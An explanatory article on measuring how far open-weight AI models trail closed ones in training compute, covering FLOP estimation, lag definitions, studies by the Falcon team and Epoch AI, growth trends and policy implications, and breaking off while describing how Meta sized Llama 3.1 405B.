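# The training-compute lag between the largest open-weight and closed AI models

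## What is compared and how a lag is calculated

The training-compute lag is how long open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, take to match the training compute of the largest closed models. Researchers usually give it in months. A lag of twelve months means that the largest open-weight model took about as much computation to train as the largest closed model of a year earlier.

Most of the models compared are large language models, programs that generate text by passing the preceding text through billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the process of setting these numbers. Some developers, such as Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI in China, have published the weights of large models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models without publishing the weights.

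Training runs are worth comparing because more computation has generally produced more capable models, and because computation requires money and chips. The European Union's AI Act relies on the same connection when it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defends training compute as the best proxy for capability available before a model's release, though an imperfect one, since better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. A lag in compute is therefore not the same as a lag in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models, found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed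 ones by an average of four months on its index of test results, but the lag in compute could be much longer or shorter.

### Training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction. Some authors count the pair as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, to match how chip makers state performance.

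An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.

For language models a short rule gives the total from two numbers. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), and in that pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is 2 FLOP per parameter. Then the training program works out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction (the backward pass). This costs about twice as much, because each layer of the model needs two calculations, each about the size of the forward pass: how the error depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends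 on the layer's input. Two plus four makes six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put the cost at about 6N operations per training token, where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those in the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Over a whole run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, illustrates the rule. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the model's size as 405 billion parameters and its pre-training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

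The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute per token as passages get longer. Erben and colleagues checked the effect on Llama 3.1 405B, where about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000 tokens and the rest used passages of about 8,000. A detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the simple rule gives. That error is negligible compared with the others in this subject, but the rule would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

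The rule counts only active parameters, which matters a great deal for recent models. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for any given token. An expert that does not run for a token does no arithmetic on it in either pass, so it adds nothing to the training compute for that token. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, but Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that only 104 billion are active for each token, because each token passes through just 16 of 896 experts.

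Counting all the parameters can reverse a comparison. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). With the active parameters, the rule gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirteenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Using the full trillion would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly make Kimi K2's training run look more than twice as large as Llama's.

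The rule needs a parameter count and a token count, and developers of closed models seldom publish either. The other common method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, works through the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model from OpenAI whose training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods typically agree, differing by at most a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs. Where neither method is possible, Epoch AI infers the compute from a model's test scores, which gives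 a far less precise "imputed" estimate.

Most published totals cover pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. They inconsistently include the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions or to reason. Epoch AI's *Records* database gives fine-tuning compute for only 7% of its models, compared with 38% for training compute.

Compute totals usually also exclude failed runs and small trial runs. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving these out because they contribute to a developer's general knowledge, not to the parameters of the final model. The total therefore covers one successful run, which can use much less compute than the whole project.

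### Open-weight, closed, and the date of a release

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The licence may restrict some uses, and the developer may keep the data and code private. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the term the same way, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users must be free to modify the parameters. People often call these models "open source", but most are less open than that term implies. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The state of open source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

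A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and offers access only through a product or a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. A model that a company has trained but never released counts as neither open nor closed. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore cover only released models, and can miss a larger training run that a developer has finished but is holding back.

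Calculating a lag also requires choosing between two plausible release dates when a developer offers a model as a product first and publishes the weights later. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. xAI, by contrast, published the weights of Grok-2 about a year after the model first came out.

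A model's first release date is the better guide to when a developer of open-weight models could manage a training run of that size. For measuring the lag between open and closed models, however, the date the weights were released is more consistent, because the model was closed until outsiders could download it. Databases do not always distinguish the two dates. The "publication date" in Epoch AI's records may be the date of publication, announcement or release. If only the month is known, the date defaults to the 15th. If only the year is known, it defaults to 1 July, which could be wrong by six months.

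### Four ways to express the gap

All but one of the measures below start from two running records. The open record on a given date is the largest training compute of any open-weight model released by then, and the closed record is the equivalent for closed models. Each record stays flat until a model of that type with more training compute is released, then rises.

The *compute ratio* is the simplest measure, and it involves no dates except the one on which someone takes it:

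compute ratio = closed record ÷ open record, on the same date

A ratio of 10 means that the largest closed run used ten times the compute of the largest open one.

The *matched-compute lag* turns the gap into time by looking backwards from the open record:

matched-compute lag = today's date − the date when a closed model first used at least as much compute as today's open record

"Today" can be any date. If no closed model has used that much compute, open models are ahead and there is no lag. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same logic to test scores. It plots each record-setting open model by the number of months since the earliest proprietary model with the same score.

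The *catch-up time* starts from one particular closed model and looks forwards:

catch-up time = the date of the first open-weight model with at least as much training compute − the closed model's release date

Each closed model has its own catch-up time. If no open run has yet equalled a closed model, its catch-up time is known only to be at least the time that has passed so far. An average that includes only the models already equalled will tend to be too short, because it leaves out the others, which are often the largest.

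The *trend lag* uses many models instead of the record-holders alone. An analyst plots training compute against release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and fits one line to the open models and another to the closed ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines:

trend lag = the date when the open line reaches a given level of compute − the date when the closed line reaches it

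If both lines rise by 0.7 per year in base-10 logarithms, which is fivefold growth, and the closed line lies 0.7 above the open one, the lag is one year at every level of compute. With fitted lines, no single model determines the lag, but the result depends on which models the analyst includes, such as the five largest at any time or every model above some size. If the lines have different slopes, the lag changes with the level of compute, and a published figure holds only for the level or date at which it was measured.

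### Turning a ratio into months

A ratio becomes a number of months once there is a growth rate to go with it. If closed compute multiplies by a factor *g* every year, then *m* months ago it was smaller than today by a factor of *g* to the power *m*/12. Setting that factor equal to the compute ratio and solving for *m* gives

months = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. With that rate, a tenfold ratio is 12 × 2.303 ÷ 1.609, or about 17 months. A twofold ratio is about 5 months. Because of the logarithm, a hundredfold ratio is only twice as many months as a tenfold one.

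The calculated lag is less sensitive to the choice of growth rate than to errors in the compute figures. Epoch AI also gives a slower rate, 4.4-fold a year, for AI models of all kinds since 2010. At that rate, the tenfold ratio is a lag of nearly 19 months rather than 17. Entries that Epoch AI labels "Confident", its most reliable category, may still be off by a factor of three in either direction, which is about 8 months at fivefold annual growth. Entries labelled "Likely" may be off by a factor of ten, or 17 months, so if a calculated lag of a few months rests on a "Likely" estimate, there could easily be no lag.

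The formula also assumes smooth growth, which is its most misleading assumption because records move in jumps. If the closed record has not moved for a year, the formula still assumes it was climbing throughout, and so understates the lag. A jump in the closed record last week would make the formula overstate the lag, because the ratio rises sharply even though the date when a closed model first matched the open record has not changed.

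The formula uses the growth rate of closed models, so the lag estimates how long ago the largest closed models used as much training compute as the largest open ones do now. It does not forecast how long open models will take to reach today's closed record, which depends on their own growth rate. If open compute only doubled each year, closing a tenfold gap would take about 40 months, not the 17 given by the formula, and the closed record would presumably have risen by then.

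### One date, several answers

The measures can give very different results for the same models. July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B came out, is a good test case because only three training runs matter. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate) |
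| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | closed | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 (estimate) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4's estimated compute, and it did so 16 months after GPT-4's release. So GPT-4's catch-up time is 16 months. (The same two release dates lie behind a figure about capability: TIME reported in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the abilities of the first GPT-4.)

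The matched-compute lag on the same day is less than half as long. It is measured from when a closed model first used as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which used 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. On these estimates, that first closed model was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, about 7.5 months earlier.

Both figures are correct. The catch-up time of sixteen months runs from GPT-4 to the first open-weight model trained at its scale, Llama 3.1 405B. The matched-compute lag of seven and a half months is the age of the closed frontier that Llama 3.1 405B matched in July. The figures differ because no open model of GPT-4's scale came out between the two. A smaller open model released a few months before Llama 3.1 405B, with compute just above GPT-4's, would have shortened the catch-up time without changing the matched-compute lag in July. Writers can therefore use the same data to make open models look far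 behind, by quoting the first figure, or close, by quoting the second.

Calculating the lag from the compute ratio gives a third answer. In July 2024, the closed record was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 1.3 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At fivefold annual growth, that ratio converts to a lag of about 2 months. This is an example of the flat-record problem, because on Epoch AI's estimates the closed record had not grown since December 2023. Had it kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP by July, and the ratio would have been about 3.6.

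The 16-month catch-up time and the 7.5-month matched-compute lag both depend on estimates for closed models that Epoch AI marks as low-precision. The matched-compute lag is more sensitive to errors in those estimates. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra took a quarter less compute than estimated, it would fall just below Llama 3.1 405B. The earliest match might then be OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, whose estimate, imputed from test scores, is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Llama 3.1 405B's. The lag would then shrink to two months or disappear. If GPT-4 instead took twice its estimated compute, it would be the first match, and the lag would be 16 months. GPT-4 would also have no completed catch-up time in that case, because Llama 3.1 405B would not have caught up with it.

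The catch-up time changes less if the estimate for GPT-4 is too high. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, used an estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 actually used less than that, open-weight models caught up in June, after 15 months instead of 16.

### How a standing record ages

The matched-compute lag runs to today from the date when a closed model first matched the training compute of the largest open-weight model. Until a larger open-weight run appears, that starting date stays fixed and the lag grows by one month every month.

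For Llama 3.1 405B, the lag was about 7.5 months on the day of its release. If the model still held the open record a year later, the lag would be 19.5 months, and after two years 31.5 months, even if closed developers had trained nothing larger in the meantime. The compute ratio, by contrast, stays constant while neither record changes, and rises only when a closed developer releases a model trained with more compute than the previous closed record.

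A new open-weight compute record does not necessarily shorten the lag. Suppose that in July 2025 someone had released an open-weight model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra would still be the first closed model at that level, so the matched-compute lag would stay at 19.5 months. The lag would shorten only if the open model used more than 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because the first closed model at that level came out after Gemini 1.0 Ultra. On a graph, the lag climbs steadily and drops only when a new open model is large enough to be matched with a later closed model.

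A matched-compute lag depends on when it is measured. A lag measured on the day an open model is released shows how far behind its developer was then, and it changes afterwards only if the estimates do. A lag measured later also includes the time since the largest open-weight model was released. It can be long either because open developers tried to match the closed runs and failed or because they chose to train smaller models, and the number doesn't show which.

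## Two studies that measured the lag from model databases

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli et al., 2023), a paper from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi about its own open-weight models, gave an early estimate of the lag. It plotted language models by pre-training compute over time and put the open ones about 18 months behind the closed ones, adding that the gap was not widening. In November 2024, a report from Epoch AI estimated the lag at about one year. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap shrank by six months.

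### The Falcon team's 18 months

The 18-month figure appears in a chart caption, without a range or an explanation of how it was calculated. The rest of the paper contains enough numbers to check whether the figure is plausible.

Almazrouei and colleagues measure compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second does in 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training Falcon-180B, the largest model in the Falcon series, took 43,500 petaflop-days, or 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the same total for the model's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. Training Llama 3.1 405B the following year took ten times as much compute.

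The chart accompanies a short history of large language models that starts with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. After about a year, GPT-3 set off what the Falcon team calls a "scaling frenzy". The developers of GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM published the models' weights. Other developers kept larger models closed, including DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG. The history ends with Meta's open-weight LLaMA models and two closed models from 2023, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, which had much larger compute budgets than their predecessors.

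GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were also the hardest to place on a chart, because neither OpenAI nor Google had published the model's size or the amount of training data. In an appendix on undocumented models, the Falcon team complained of "scant promotional technical reports". It used parameter and token counts reported by CNBC for the largest PaLM 2 model, and leaks summarised by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, for GPT-4. On these figures, the largest PaLM 2 had twice the parameters of Falcon-180B and trained on a similar amount of text, so it used about twice the compute. GPT-4 "allegedly" used four to five times as much compute as Falcon-180B, or 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 is slightly higher.

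The 18-month lag fits these figures if closed training compute was growing about fivefold a year. Suppose that GPT-4, released in March 2023, lay on the closed trend line. Falcon-180B used a quarter or a fifth of GPT-4's compute, a level the line would have reached 10 to 12 months before GPT-4's release, in the spring of 2022. The institute released Falcon-180B's weights in September 2023, which gives a trend lag of 16 to 18 months. The matched-compute lag on the same day would have been only six months if GPT-4 was the first closed model to exceed Falcon-180B's compute.

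The estimate also depended on leaks about GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 had used twice the leaked amount, the reconstruction would give a lag about five months longer, and if it had used half, about five months shorter.

The claim that the gap was not widening is harder to support. The team acknowledged that open models trained with more than 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, were still rare. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, just below that threshold. Falcon-180B used 4.5 times as much as Llama 2. Without it, Llama 2 would have been the largest open run discussed in the paper, and the lag would have been about 11 months longer, assuming compute grew fivefold a year. So the steady gap seems to have depended largely on the model the paper introduced. The claim could still be true, since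 Falcon-180B was an open-weight model, but a single large run is weak evidence for a trend.

### Epoch AI's report of November 2024

Epoch AI's report, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, used much more data. According to TIME, the researchers, led by Ben Cottier, analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared open and closed models by training compute and by scores on standardised tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

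TIME described an open model as one that anyone can download, modify and use for almost any purpose. The Llama models fit this definition, although Meta's licence forbids military use and Meta doesn't publish the training data or code. TIME's definition is therefore close to that of an open-weight model.

Cottier said that the best open model performed on a par with closed models, "but with a lag of about one year". This lag refers to performance, and TIME reported no separate figure for training compute, so it is not directly comparable with the Falcon team's 18 months, which concerns pre-training compute alone. However, the one-year figure is consistent with the compute records. Llama 3.1 405B still held the open record in November 2024, and by then its matched-compute lag had grown from 7.5 months to about 11 months.

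Epoch AI's database has rules about which models enter it. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets at least one of four criteria:

- its paper has more than 1,000 citations;
- it achieved the best result so far on a well-known benchmark;
- it has historical importance;
- a product with significant use relies on it.

These criteria probably matter little for the compute records, because a model large enough to set a record will usually meet one of them. They matter more for a line fitted to many models, because a mid-sized open-weight model that few people cite or use may never enter the database. Both the open and closed lines also omit models for which Epoch AI has no compute estimate.

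The compute estimates also rest on different kinds of evidence. In its list of the largest models, Epoch AI derives GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and duration, while its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines hardware details with an estimate from test scores. The figure for Inflection-2.5, a closed model from Inflection AI, depends on an assumption. Inflection AI reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which had taken 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much and entered 1.0 × 10^25.

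The correction is small and reasonable, but it bases some compute figures partly on a model's performance, so studies of the lag can no longer compare compute fully independently of performance. If an unusually efficient closed model scores well, the imputed estimate will tend to overstate its compute and therefore the closed lead. The Falcon team's leaked figures did not have this problem, but they had a larger one, since nobody outside the companies could check them.

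### The fivefold growth trend

Epoch AI explained in 2024 how it arrived at fivefold annual growth for frontier language models, the rate behind the usual conversion of compute ratios into months. The researchers took language models released since June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. From these they kept each model that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They then fitted several curves to the logarithm of compute against release date:

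- a straight line, meaning constant exponential growth;
- a line with one bend, where the growth rate changes;
- a line with a jump as well as a bend;
- a curve that keeps getting steeper.

The researchers compared them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. They also repeated the fits on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the results depended on particular models. The bent line scored better than the straight one in 98% of the resamplings. The bend falls around June 2020, after which compute grew 5.0-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3. The line with a jump fitted about as well as the bent line and gave 6.7-fold growth, so Epoch AI did not rule out a rate of up to sevenfold a year.

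Growth was faster before the bend because language models were catching up with other kinds of AI. Early language models were small compared with the largest AI systems, so developers could scale them up quickly without unprecedented hardware or spending. By the time of GPT-3, language models were among the largest AI models of any kind, and their growth slowed to roughly the pace of the field.

Epoch AI's later estimates are close to the first but more precise. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fitted a single straight line to frontier models since 2020 and found 4.8-fold annual growth. Epoch AI now summarises the trend for language models as roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The version Epoch AI updated in November 2026 follows the five largest models at a time instead of ten.

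The last column of this table converts a tenfold compute ratio into months at each central rate. The number of months depends more on the choice of models than on the choice of year.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Months for a tenfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable AI models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 | 20 |
| Ten largest AI models of any kind | from 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 19 |
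| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 | 12 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 | 17 |
| Frontier models, single straight line | since 2020 | 4.8× | 4.1–5.6 | 18 |
| Frontier language models, current summary | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 | 17 |

The 9.5-fold rate is an outlier and would be the wrong one for converting between a compute ratio and a lag, because it covers the years of catching up and includes many models far below the frontier. At the current interval of 4- to 6-fold growth per year, a tenfold ratio corresponds to a lag of 15 to 20 months. The wider interval from 2024 gives 14 to 24 months.

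Even the narrower trend is not quite what the conversion calls for, because Epoch AI's lists can include open-weight models as well as closed ones. And the largest run at any time may grow at a different rate from the top five or ten. Epoch AI tested its trend by starting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and projecting forwards:

| Model | Projection at 4× a year (FLOP) | Projection at 5× a year (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
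|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

Both estimates lie between the two projections. Training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and at the same rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and calls it the largest known run. At 4.3-fold annual growth, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to a lag of 19 months, two months longer than at the usual rate.

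Compute growth may also slow, because part of it has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI found were lengthening by about 1.4 times a year. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely under current conditions, because a developer that waits can use better chips and methods. If run lengths stopped increasing and nothing else changed, annual growth would fall from 4.8-fold to about 3.4-fold. The lag could then lengthen even if the ratio of closed to open compute stayed the same, with a tenfold ratio representing 22 months of closed progress instead of 18.

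### Forecasts of larger open-weight runs

In late 2024 there were good reasons to expect the lag to shrink. Meta had just released an open-weight model with an estimated training compute above that of the original GPT-4, and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had written in July that future Llama models should become the most advanced in the industry. TIME reported that Llama 4 could narrow the lag further if Meta released it openly, as most observers expected. The Llama 4 models whose weights Meta released in April 2025 took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B.

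Epoch AI's growth figures for individual companies were consistent with the forecast. Up to May 2024, the training compute of Meta's largest models had grown sevenfold a year, compared with fivefold at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If those rates had held, Meta would have narrowed the gap by a factor of 1.4 each year, equivalent to about two and a half months of lag. But the 90% interval was 5 to 10 for Meta and 3 to 10 for OpenAI, so their training compute may well have been growing at the same rate. A company's growth rate also doesn't indicate whether it will publish the weights of its next model.

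Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the training compute of the largest open-weight models had grown fivefold per year from there, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP in about March 2025. No open-weight model of that size appeared by then.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, without separating open from closed. It expected about ten by 2026 and tens to hundreds by 2030. The projection depends on how quickly chips get cheaper for a given performance, how long training runs last, and how developers divide their compute among models. It probably undercounts models far behind the frontier, because fewer of these meet the notability criteria or have public documentation. This would particularly affect open-weight models if they passed 10^26 FLOP only after closed models had moved well beyond it. The projection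 doesn't support any particular date for the first open-weight run on that scale, because all ten models could be closed.

### The lag as a window for policymakers

Cottier and colleagues argued that the lag gives policymakers and AI companies time to assess the abilities of frontier models before open models have them too.

The argument depends on closed models being easier to control. A company that runs a closed model can restrict who uses it, change its safeguards, or withdraw it. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and licence terms are hard to enforce. As a recent example, TIME cited a Reuters report that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old version of Llama, despite Meta's ban on such uses. If new abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, and those runs are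 closed, governments can learn about a danger while a few companies still control access to the models. Governments can also test models before release. The US AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 to collaborate on such testing.

Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, told TIME that if the gap widens, regulators can concentrate on closed models, because any new danger will appear there first and there is a company to regulate. She said that if the gap narrows, they will have to decide whether and how to regulate the development of open models, which has no central body to deal with.

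A regulator who has just seen a new closed model needs to know how long it will be before an open one matches it. The relevant measure is therefore the catch-up time, which was 16 months for GPT-4, and not the much shorter matched-compute lag. The regulator can have somewhat more time than this if the company lets outsiders test its model before release.

The main objection is that an open-weight model may match a closed one's abilities with much less compute, and therefore sooner. TIME mentioned this caveat in its account of the report. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which scored close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

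Epoch AI estimated that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. If the remaining third came from better methods, and open developers could use those methods while also increasing their compute fivefold a year, they would close a gap in ability in two-thirds of the time needed to close the same gap in compute. By this rough calculation, the advantage from a tenfold lead in compute would last about 11 months instead of 17.

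Even that may be too long, because developers can use a closed model to improve their own as soon as it is on sale. In distillation, they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Releasing a closed model would then help shorten the time policymakers have before open models catch up. Average scores can also miss an advantage of open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, told TIME that they may outperform closed models after further training for a specific task. A regulator worried about one dangerous task would want to know what an adapted open model could do, which a general index doesn't measure.

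Epoch AI's later measurements of ability support the objection. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, both much shorter than the 2024 figure of one year. Between the two later measurements, the gap on Epoch AI's capability index grew by one point, from 7 to 8, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called this a slight widening. The drop since 2024 is harder to interpret because the 2024 figure did not come from the index.

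The window seems to be longer for at least one ability that worries governments, hacking. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

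## Open-weight training runs up to Llama 3.1 405B, from developers' own figures

Training compute can be estimated as six operations per active parameter per token. For most open-weight models, both counts are public, since the parameter count can be read from the downloaded files and the developer usually reports the number of training tokens. On these figures, the largest open-weight training run grew 45-fold in a year, from Llama 2 70B in July 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest closed run grew about 2.4-fold over the same year, from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the ratio of closed to open compute fell from 25 to 1.3.

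The table applies the rule to the models that set the open record. It also includes Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2, whose developers published no token counts.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
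| Grok-1 | xAI | March 2024 | 6 × 78.5 billion × unknown | unknown |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 24 July 2024 | Epoch AI's estimate from indirect evidence | 2.1 × 10^25 |

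### From Llama 2 to Nemotron-4

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that pre-training the whole Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which allows a second estimate of the compute. Epoch AI attributes 1.72 million of those hours to the 70B model. At the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the 70B model's hours come to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 8% below the figure from parameters and tokens.

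Falcon-180B raised the record 4.5-fold two months later. Almazrouei and colleagues trained it on up to 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud and described it as the largest openly documented pre-training run. They reported using 43,500 petaflop-days of compute, which would take that many chips about 85 days at 40% utilisation.

Grok-1 may have held the record for a month. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the model has 314 billion parameters, of which 25% are active for each token, and its pre-training ended in October 2023, five months before the company released the weights. xAI gave no token count, describing the training data only as "a large amount of text data". Grok-1 would have needed just over 8 trillion tokens to pass Falcon-180B. That is plausible, since Databricks's open-weight DBRX, released the same month as Grok-1, trained on 12 trillion. (DBRX has only 36 billion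 active parameters, so its run took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than Falcon-180B's.) But even with 15 trillion tokens, Grok-1 would have taken only 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would have needed 39 trillion to stay ahead of Nemotron-4 340B in June. The missing token count therefore makes little difference to the record after the spring of 2024.

For Llama 3 70B, the estimate based on chip-hours is more than 50% higher than the one based on parameters and tokens. Parameters and tokens give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI also multiplied the 6.4 million chip-hours that Meta reported by the H100's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 43%, and got 9.8 × 10^24. Its database uses the geometric mean of the two estimates, 7.9 × 10^24.

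The lower figure is probably closer. Apertus 70B, a later Swiss model, has as many parameters as Llama 3 70B and was trained on as many tokens. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates the compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% more than the simple rule gives. The run took about 6 million chip-hours on hardware of the same generation, not counting failures and downtime. So 6.4 million chip-hours is about right for a run of Llama 3 70B's size, and the assumed utilisation of 43% was probably too high.

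Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B then nearly tripled the record. Nvidia intended the model mainly for generating synthetic text to train smaller models, and chose a size that would fit on a single server with eight H100s. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) doesn't give the training time, but it does give the speed. In the main stage, 6,144 H100s processed 2,304 passages of 4,096 tokens every 8 seconds. At that speed, the stage's 7.6 trillion tokens took about 75 days. With the reported utilisation of 41%, the chips did 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of useful work. Two shorter stages on fewer chips and a final trillion tokens bring the total to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming Nvidia trained on the final trillion at the same speed.

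This is within 4% of the figure from parameters and tokens, but the two figures aren't independent. Developers calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model requires by the number the chips could have done at peak speed, so multiplying by utilisation gives back the same count. The check shows that Nvidia's published numbers are consistent with one another, and it would have exposed a wrong token count or step time.

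### How Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B

Meta started from a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and then worked out what size of model to train with it. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. To find the best balance, Meta trained small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. For each budget, it measured how well models of different sizes predicted text kept out of the training data, fitted a parabola to the errors, and took the lowest point as the best size.

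These lowest points gave Meta a formula for the best number of training tokens at any budget *C*:

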